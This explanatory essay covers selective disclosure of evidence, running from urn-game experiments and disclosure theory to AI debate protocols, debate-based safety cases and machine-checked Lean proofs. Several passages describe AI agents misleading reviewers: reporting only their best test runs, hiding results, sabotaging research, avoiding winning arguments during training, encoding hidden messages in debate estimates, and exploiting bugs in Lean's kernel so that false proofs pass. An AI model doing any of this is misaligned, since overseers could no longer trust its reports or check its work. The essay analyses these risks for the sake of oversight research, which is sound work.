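Senders with no spare balls hid about a third of the balls they had. The theory allows some hiding, because hiding a D makes no difference to a receiver who assumes the worst, but senders hid more than that. When they had 10 or 50 balls, they showed almost as many as they could and chose good ones. If an A counts as 4 points and a D or a missing ball as 1, the average rose from 2.31 to 3.63 when senders with K = 1 had 10 balls instead of one. Over half of all senders showed the best balls available in at least 80 percent of rounds.

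Receivers understood part of this. After seeing a single A, they guessed 0.82 on average when N was 1, which is exactly right. When N was 50, their average guess fell to 0.64. The right guess would have been 0.50 if every sender had shown the best ball available, but some didn't, so it was a little higher. Even allowing for how senders actually behaved, receivers in that version guessed 10 points too high on average.

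In the experiment, selection misled receivers more than concealment did overall, because it was much more common. When N equaled K and the sender showed nothing, receivers guessed 10 points too high with one ball and 15 points too high with three. Their mistakes about selected balls were about as large. Farina and colleagues can account for both mistakes by assuming that some receivers take evidence at face value, ignoring how the sender chose it and drawing no conclusion from silence.

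With K = 1, N affected real players less than the theory predicts. Informativeness after receivers' mistakes fell only from 0.31 to 0.23 as N rose from 1 to 50, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With K = 3, the fall from 0.59 to 0.15 was large and clear.

### Senders who didn't want to mislead

When N was 50, senders' disclosures were far more informative than predicted, largely because of a minority whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, but often showed poor ones when it was yellow. They couldn't lie in this game, and apparently they didn't want to mislead with true evidence either.

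In the version with K = 3 and N = 50, 17 percent of senders behaved this way. They earned an average of 51 points per round, compared with 65 for senders who selected as the theory predicts. With N = 10, the share was 9 percent and the gap was larger, with an average of 32 points compared with 60.

An AI system with this disposition would be a valuable research assistant even if reviewers didn't know how many tests it had run. But they would need a reason to believe it had the disposition, and a good report from it would look the same as a good report from a system that selects which results to report. Training on approval would also tend to remove the disposition.

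### Why forcing disclosure does little

The usual remedy for concealment is mandatory disclosure, as with nutrition labels. In this game, such a rule would require the sender to show exactly K balls. When N is 10 or 50, senders already show between 95 and 100 percent of K, so the rule would change almost nothing. Similarly, an AI agent that has to report three runs can comply by reporting the best three of 50.

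Compulsory disclosure could affect more senders when N equals K, but it would also stop deception-averse senders from hiding a misleadingly good ball. When Farina and colleagues simulated the rule for the one-ball version, informativeness stayed at 0.32 if receivers kept guessing as before and rose to 0.34 if the rule led them to interpret each ball correctly on average.

Farina and colleagues discuss three other rules that might reduce selection:

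- The receiver can specify which items the sender must report. This reduces N, which usually helps if N is large, but could hurt if the sender had just enough choice to make the evidence more informative.
- The receiver can ask for more items. In theory, raising K always helps. In the experiment it helped a lot when N was 10, but not when N was 50, where informativeness after receivers' mistakes was 0.23 with one ball and 0.15 with three (not a statistically significant difference).
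- The sender can summarize all the evidence in a standard form, such as an average. Some information gets lost, and someone has to verify that the summary covers everything.

The third rule suits repeated test runs, because an average over all 50 runs is easy to read and hard to distort. But a reviewer can't check the average without knowing that there were 50 runs.

### Tests that the receiver can't see

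In the urn game, both players know N, and the sender can't change it. Real researchers often choose how many tests to run, and may be the only ones who know the number. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, studies a sender whose research effort the receiver can't observe. In equilibrium, the sender does more research than if the receiver could observe it, and discloses all of it.

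If reviewers expect ten results and an agent shows seven, they will assume that the other three were bad. An agent that ran only seven tests can't prove it, so it has to run all ten to avoid looking dishonest. The extra tests are a burden on the agent, but they can be useful to everyone else. Henry points out that a law requiring researchers to disclose all their results could therefore make society worse off. He also finds cases where the agent does withhold evidence, which makes such a law more attractive.

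Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who runs one public experiment and may then secretly run more. Their main example is the drug industry. Companies must register some trials in advance and report the results, but they can run further trials after a drug is approved. They sometimes hide or delay bad findings that the law requires them to report. Dai and colleagues cite research showing that only 41 percent of trials with results due to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year limit.

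Secret tests don't matter if the receiver knows exactly how many tests the sender can run. A sender with five tests left can run five pointless ones and show every result, which proves that none are missing. An AI agent with a fixed computing budget could do something similar by accounting for all of it.

The difficulty arises when the receiver is unsure of the sender's capacity. In a deployment version of an example from Dai and colleagues, reviewers reject a model if they are less than one third confident that it is safe, approve a full release if they are at least two thirds confident, and otherwise approve a limited release. The agent that tests the model gets 0 points for a rejection, 2 for a limited release and 3 for a full release. Suppose the reviewers start at 50 percent confidence. If the agent could promise to run no other tests, it would choose a public test that was equally likely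 to leave them one third or two thirds confident, and it would average 2.5 points.

Now suppose the agent might be able to run a secret, conclusive test. After a public result that leaves reviewers one-third confident that the model is safe, the agent expects a limited release and 2 points. If the secret test shows that the model is safe, the agent can publish the result and get 3. If it shows that the model is unsafe, the agent can hide the result and keep the 2. Reviewers who realize this will treat silence as slight evidence that the model is unsafe. Their confidence then falls below one third, and they can no longer approve the limited release with the same trust. This also hurts an agent that has no secret tests, because it can't prove that it has none.

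A more revealing public test avoids this. It could leave the reviewers with either zero or two-thirds confidence, which would earn the agent 2.25 points on average. The agent would gain nothing from a secret test in either case, since more evidence can't help an unsafe model or improve on a full release. Dai and colleagues prove that, in settings like this one, uncertainty about capacity can hurt the sender only if the sender's ideal public test sometimes leaves the receiver with a belief that further good news would improve. They also show that the loss is small when the receiver is nearly certain of the sender's capacity.

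Their theorems are about the sender's payoff, and reviewers could gain from this kind of uncertainty if it led to a more revealing public test. But reviewers would have to suspect hidden tests, and many receivers in the urn experiment were too trusting even when they knew N.

### Warnings between rival laboratories

A developer that warns its competitors about a danger also chooses which evidence to share. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two AI laboratories, each with a private system for detecting risks. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If a laboratory selects evidence to make a danger look worse, its rival may stop trusting shared evidence altogether, because the warning could be a trick to slow it down. To be as credible as possible, a warning must rest on evidence that the rival is close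 to verifying for itself.

The model also has a trap that makes both laboratories slow to act. Each fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a risk threshold for acting, and even a compelling warning fails to produce a joint response.

Such suspicion already exists. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model while helping others fix the vulnerabilities. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

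Ding shows that a laboratory's warning about dangerous capabilities may lead a rival to speed up, even when the rival can verify the warning completely. Advanced laboratories are more likely to discover such capabilities, so a warning is also evidence that the sender is ahead. The rival's speeding up hurts an advanced laboratory more than others because it has a lead to lose, so it withholds its findings more often.

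Suppose half of the laboratories with proof of a danger are advanced, and a rival will speed up only if it thinks the laboratory that published is at least 40 percent likely to be advanced. Suppose also that publishing has a benefit of 2 and a cost between 0 and 10, and that if the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and any other laboratory loses 1. In Ding's equilibrium, advanced laboratories publish 10 percent of their findings, the others publish 15 percent, and the rival speeds up after half of the published findings.

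If a subsidy raises the benefit of publishing from 2 to 3, these shares rise to 15 and 22.5 percent, but the rival now speeds up after three quarters of the warnings. Advanced laboratories account for 40 percent of published warnings both before and after the subsidy, so someone who studied only the warnings wouldn't notice that the race had intensified. They would also underestimate the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced laboratories, which is half. However, Ding finds that without a subsidy or other outside reward, voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident overall if the laboratory publishes only to prevent one.

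### Counting the attempts

Milgrom suggested in 1981 modeling a salesman's ability to hide information by making N a random number that the buyer can't verify, but he didn't pursue the idea. In the urn example, this uncertainty weakens the evidence. Suppose a receiver thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the sender had one ball and a 10 percent chance that the sender had 50, and then sees one A. The chance that the urn is red is 73 percent, compared with 82 percent if the sender certainly had one ball. If the receiver initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, it drops to 57 percent.

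In this way, an honest sender who drew one ball and showed it loses most of the credit for a good result. Di Tillio and colleagues likewise find that uncertainty about the amount of selection tends to harm the evaluator. A reviewer who knows N can correct for selection, and may even benefit from it, but one who doesn't know N has to discount good and bad evidence alike.

Reviewers of AI research therefore need to know N, the number of tests that could have ended up in the report, as well as have proof that the reported results are true. A server that the agent can't alter can keep this count if every test has to go through it. If the agent can also run tests elsewhere, the server's log gives only a minimum for N, and reviewers have to guess how much larger N is.

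## 2018–2026: AI debate as a way to check hard claims

Some claims in alignment research are too big for any reviewer to check in full, such as an AI agent's claim that 100,000 lines of new monitoring software contain no hidden weakness. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed having a second AI system look for flaws in such claims and rewarding it for pointing one out. Milgrom and Roberts had earlier given human rivals a similar role.

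### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game with five steps:

1. Two AI agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true things.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

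"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each agent sticks to the line of argument most likely to win, so neither mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If both play well, that line is evidence of how the others would have gone.

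The proposal depends on it being "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test. They show why it might be true with an example about counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and if her two figures add up to 169, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice has to split it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that number is prime. For a range of 2^100 numbers, which nobody could count one by one, the debate would take about 100 rounds.

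Computer scientists can state the advantage more generally. Let H be a judge who can quickly check a short statement about a question q:

- The judge answers alone: H(q)
- Alice offers an argument x: there is an x that makes H(q, x) true
- Bob can reply with y: there is an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y

Each extra turn lets the judge answer harder questions. With enough turns and perfect play, a judge with limited time can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power.

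"AI safety via debate" (2018) includes a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. When debating agents chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. The agents could select pixels but couldn't fake them, so this was a contest between two senders with verifiable evidence.

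### When the truth wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyzed a version of debate in which every argument is a true fact that the judge can verify. Each debater can reveal N facts. If the answer depends on at most N facts, the truth wins, because either debater alone can reveal them all. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

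Suppose a model is safe only if it passes 12 checks, and it passes them all, but each debater has only ten turns. The honest debater proves that the model passes ten of the checks, and the other debater talks about something else. A judge who gives each of the two remaining checks an even chance will be only 25 percent confident that the model passes all 12, even though it does. This judge is naive, like the reviewer in Milgrom and Roberts's model. A more strategic judge would notice that the opponent never produced a failed check, and infer that there wasn't one.

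Kovařík and Carey describe two other kinds of difficult question. In some, every new fact reverses the judge's opinion, so whoever speaks last has an advantage. In others, a dishonest debater can keep raising problems that sound serious and take several turns to answer, until the judge runs out of patience. Debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, because they add up to the same result in any order.

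This suggests an easy test, rerunning the debate with the speaking order reversed. If the judge ends at 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other, at least one verdict is off by 0.2 or more.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could win the prime-counting debate because he knew which half of the range was wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on human debaters arguing about physics problems in front of human judges. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, when a debater kept changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement, the opponent could question a saved copy of that debater, which didn't know what part of the argument was in dispute.

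Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can easily find the false step. Their example is RSA-2048, a huge number known to be the product of smaller primes that are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that one half must be false but can't tell which without finding a factor.

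A judge would probably be suspicious of that argument, but the physics debates produced subtler ones. The dishonest debater repeatedly picked a sub-claim that sounded relevant and had about an even chance of being false if the main answer was false. After enough steps, the debater either was defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Suppose the resulting argument has 100 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks one step at random finds the flaw 1 percent of the time. Now suppose an honest debater presents a sound 100-step argument and a dishonest opponent insists there is an error somewhere. The judge hears the same exchange in both cases, and nearly every step they check is correct. Milgrom and Roberts's argument for competition fails here because neither side can prove where the mistake is.

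### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to make Alice write out her whole argument before the debate starts, in steps that a person could follow. Bob then names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the example of an AI system that drafts a long contract. A misplaced comma could cost millions, but no expert has time to read every draft used in training.

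Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument gets. But Alice has to write out the full argument, and Bob has to be able to go through all of it. The 2018 version was more ambitious, because the debaters would have had to spell out only the parts in dispute.

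### Estimating instead of refuting

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that unfold during the debate, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

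Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that the judge checks in each round whether Bob's new estimates fit his earlier one, then decides the last sub-claim directly. Alice gains if Bob is wrong in the direction she named and loses if he isn't, and the stakes more than double with each round. If she is lying and doesn't know where the flaw is, Bob can choose probabilities that she can't tell apart from the truth. Her guesses about his mistakes are then no better than chance, so she gains nothing on average by lying. Bob needs only somewhat more computation than Alice to do this.

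The drawback is that an honest argument can fail when small doubts about its steps add up. If Bob puts 99 percent on each of 100 steps and treats them as independent, the conclusion comes out only 37 percent likely. An honest Alice who knows that all 100 steps are true can show only that Bob was off by one percentage point on each. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small errors about the sub-claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument is more stable if, for example, its conclusion follows when any two of three independent pieces of evidence hold up. If each is 90 percent likely to hold up, the conclusion is 97 percent likely, which makes it more certain than any one piece of evidence. The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument.

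In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that it shouldn't change people's minds much about how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors build up, including an ordinary proof where every step has to be right, and the protocol doesn't solve the original physics examples. Irving agreed, and the original post leaves open how many real questions have stable arguments.

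The main theorem in the original paper also contained an error, because the paper defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined as coauthors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026, a year after the first.

### Checking papers at random

In October 2026, those three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent, Alice, doing social science research. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept the claim if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

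Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If her conclusion is false, no more than half of them really do, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the two thirds she listed, and his chance of picking one that she is wrong about is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

He doesn't need to know which papers are bad. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single false one is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it may be only 1 in 50. The calculation for other numbers out of 99 is similar:

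| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest that must be false if the claim is false | Bob's lowest chance of picking a false one | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column is the sensitivity number ρ (rho), which here is one divided by Bob's lowest chance. It is exactly 4 in the two-thirds case if we ignore rounding to whole papers. To define ρ for any way of combining sub-claims, give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, such that

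sum of tᵢ over B ≥ 1, for every set B of errors that would overturn the conclusion

The smallest possible total weight is ρ. With 66 papers out of 99, a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, because it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority. The total is then 66/17, or about 3.9. If Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, his chance of hitting an error is at least 1/ρ.

Each round of the full protocol works as follows:

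1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true.
2. Bob calculates ρ. If it is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses for relying on too sensitive an argument.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to the weights, and it becomes the current claim.

After d rounds, a human judges the remaining claim. If Alice's original answer was false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 290 runs would catch a false answer 99 percent of the time. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, checking everything would mean checking 970,299 of the smallest claims. With a ρ of 50, reaching the same 99 percent would take more than half a million runs, which saves very little.

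Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better. For Bob and the judge together to be right 95 percent of the time, whether the answer is true or false, they need at least 0.9 · ρ^d human judgments, counting both real ones and Bob's predictions of them. In the example with a ρ of 4, that is 58. This lower bound applies when the smallest claims are all different and the debaters can learn about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. Li and colleagues point out that computer scientists have far more powerful methods for checking programs, but these rely on reading the program's code, which nobody can do with a person's judgment.

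The new protocol also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. For every question, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The earlier guarantee held only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's.

### What the theorems assume

The guarantees apply only if Alice can split a claim into sub-claims so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single one. When the conclusion requires every sub-claim to be true, ρ equals the number of sub-claims. Many safety arguments have this form. For example, a monitoring system might protect against sabotage only if it records every action, the agent can't switch it off, and someone reads the alerts. More evidence for each part would help only if the pieces of evidence don't share a hidden error.

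The theorems also assume that the human judges the smallest claims correctly. Suppose the judge is wrong at random 5 percent of the time, ρ is 4, and there are three rounds. An honest Alice will lose 5 percent of her debates, while an Alice with a false answer might lose only 6.4 percent, because the debate reaches a false claim just once in 64 runs. It would take thousands of runs to tell the two apart. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats human error more realistically, in a setting with a single AI system. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and each user has to supply both rates.

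Random mistakes average out over many runs, but a consistent bias doesn't, and a debater could learn to steer toward claims the judge gets wrong. In the discussion with Barnes and others, Irving called such bias "a big issue", particularly for automated safety research, because people like to believe that new safety methods will work.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the data center. They would have to defend four claims:

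- Training has made the agent about as good at the debate game as it can get.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small, known share of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
- Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim could fail if the agent avoids some winning arguments to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Their safety case also requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and human judges who are reliable on the questions they see. They don't think a strong safety case of this kind is possible yet.

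The fourth claim also limits what the safety case can cover. A few bad answers across thousands of research questions may do little damage, but a decision to deploy a new model can depend on a single answer.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Early experiments gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reviews studies in which debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see. When the debaters had no such text, judges who read debates didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one.

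Their own experiments tested this harder case with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. In the comparison, called consultancy, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was false half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

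| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, debate and majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| People, debate and vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

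All three gains for people who read debates were statistically significant. But the individual judges started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may just be a return toward that level. With about 100 people per condition, 57.6 percent is also hard to tell apart from guessing. The votes did better, as did people who were at least 75 percent confident after the debate, 74 percent of whom were right. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

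Among the AI judges in the table, only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up more often than a copy that alone held the wrong one. But for panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Carro and colleagues set out to test the work of Voudouris and colleagues, who had argued on theoretical grounds that varied juries could make it harder for debaters to exploit a judge's errors.

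The agents in these debates had not been trained to debate, whereas the 2018 proposal was about training them to do so. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that did use debate in training. In one, it reduced reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly. In the other, it improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge. Relying on a weaker judge may also get harder over time. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a 2025 comparison of four oversight games found that debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but that every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

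Accuracy of 65 percent is far too low for a safety decision. Barnes has argued that experiments should test whether well-trained, engaged judges reach the right answer very reliably, instead of whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

### Right verdicts and chosen arguments

Even when a debate always ends in the right verdict, the debaters can choose which true evidence to present. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins. But many sets of true evidence would prove it, and the debater can pick one that also suggests the owners neglected maintenance. Nobody asked about that, and the opponent has no reason to contest it. An AI agent could likewise prove that a training method failed using examples that also make a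 rival method look good.

Holland and colleagues worked out how Alice could hide a message in a protocol from the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, in which she reports a probability at each step and Bob can challenge it. Honest estimates vary a little by chance, so the judge has to tolerate small errors. Alice can therefore shift every report slightly, in a direction that depends on the hidden message, and still win about as often as before. The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift, until she has conveyed the whole message. If she halves the shift, she needs about four times as many rounds to convey the same amount.

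As a partial remedy, they let Bob challenge the average error over a run of recent rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds can reveal a steady shift one tenth the size of the smallest shift that a single-round check can detect, but the judge has to do more work. Alice could still escape this check by alternating the direction of her shifts in a pattern the reader knows, because the shifts would cancel out in the average.

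## Machine-checked proofs up to November 2026

The debate protocols rely on a person to judge the last small claim correctly. In a machine-checked proof, a computer program does that job by verifying every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, such as Lean. Such a proof is probably the closest thing in AI research to the furnace salesman's laboratory report.

### How a proof assistant works

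Lean is a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking such proofs. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author writes the statement in Lean and then gives steps like these:

1. a is even, so a = 2m for some whole number m.
2. b is even, so b = 2n for some whole number n.
3. Therefore a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is even.

Every step must follow from a definition, a rule of logic or an earlier result, and a small program called the kernel checks this. If the author wrote 2(m + n + 1) in the third step, the kernel would reject the proof. The author can be a person or an AI system and can use any tools to find the steps, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

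A reader who trusts Lean's kernel can accept a theorem without trusting the author or being able to follow the proof, but still has to understand the statement. Lean keeps the statement separate from the proof, and the statement can be one line long even when the proof is a million lines.

Authors can also build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Formal proofs used to take people a very long time to write. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, whose formal proof took about 20 years of human labor and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had first proved in the 1990s. The project produced 13 million lines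 in 11 days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) noted in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code, which had 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Reading the code at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

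The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two mathematicians also published detailed records of their own checks, Rubinstein in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Sutherland in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| What had to be true | Who checked it | Result |
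|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory | Correct |
| The code compiles | Rubinstein, Sutherland and dozens of others | No errors |
| The code proves that statement and no other | The Lean community, with two independent comparison programs | Exact match |
| Every step is valid | Rubinstein with two kernels, Sutherland with four | All accepted it |

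Rubinstein and Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. This check is needed because Lean would accept a one-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis if an author had added the hypothesis as an axiom.

The statement itself is short. In ordinary notation, it reads:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

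On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a much shorter proof of the same theorem, about 76,000 lines in its compact edition. Rubinstein confirmed it the next day with six kernels, and Sutherland's checks gave the same result.

Anthropic had an interest in people believing the result, but nobody had to trust Anthropic, because a computer could check the proof. The fastest of Sutherland's checks on the original proof took just over three minutes on a large computer. Explaining the proof is taking longer, and Rubinstein's draft guide, dated November 22, has 265 pages and still depends on 13 hypotheses it doesn't prove. Mathematicians could be sure the theorem was true before they had a complete explanation of why in ordinary mathematical language.

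### Why failed attempts don't matter

Readers don't need to know how many proofs Alpöge and Claude tried and abandoned, because no number of attempts can produce a valid proof of a false statement. The number of attempts matters more for test scores, since a weak training method can get a good score by luck.

Suppose an agent makes N attempts to get a false claim past a checker that wrongly accepts a share e of flawed proofs. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

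1 − (1 − e)^N

If e is zero, an agent has no chance of getting a flawed proof accepted, no matter how many times it tries. But if the checkers are people who miss 2 percent of flawed proofs, an agent that tries 100 times has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. A reviewer who sees only the accepted proof and knows that the checkers are 98 percent reliable would trust it far too much.

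### Proofs in ordinary language

Many AI-written proofs are still checked in this less reliable way. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, more than half of them without any Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of those because of a sign error, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

*Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which some AI agents design algorithms and write proofs in ordinary language, and others review them. The reviews made the proofs much more rigorous, but Kulkarni says they can't guarantee correctness any more than human peer review can. The system also found a flaw in a proof about a method for releasing data without exposing individuals, which human researchers had published in 2020. A counterexample with three items refuted the proof, and a test of the method's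 software showed that it didn't provide the promised privacy.

A Lean proof published alongside an ordinary one doesn't necessarily show that the ordinary one is right. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was correct.

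Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. The Lean code does establish the final theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the paper is wrong. But a researcher who reuses an intermediate step from the paper may be relying on a claim that no computer has checked.

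### When the checker has a bug

A kernel is software, so its error rate isn't quite zero. The Collatz conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted because of a bug the proof exploited. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, recounts that the developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

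A second kernel, nanoda, should have caught the error, but a week-old version of it had a different bug, so the false proof passed both kernels. Failed attempts could start to matter again here, because an agent that searches long enough might find a bug instead of a proof, and the bug would let the false proof pass every time it is checked.

Experts disagreed about how much a second checker helps. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a main kernel had accepted. He compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that doesn't work either. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

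Lean's developers have since proved a checker correct. Claude wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that anything it accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, closely supervised the work. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the software that turns its code into a running program. The developers therefore made another version in a different programming language, since the two are unlikely to share a bug. The original Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so the argument is slightly circular, but a false proof would now have to get past a lot of independent software.

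Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* nevertheless puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead.

### Who chooses the theorem

Selection can't make a false theorem look proved, but an agent can choose which theorems to prove. Suppose an agent must show that a piece of monitoring software is secure. It tries to prove 20 properties, succeeds with three and reports only those. All three hold, but a reviewer who takes them as typical of the 20 will be as wrong as one who sees only the best three test scores.

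The agent can also choose its assumptions. If it can't prove that the software records every command, it can assume that no two commands arrive at the same moment and try again. The failed attempts suggest that the final proof depends on the added assumption, though they don't affect whether that proof is valid.

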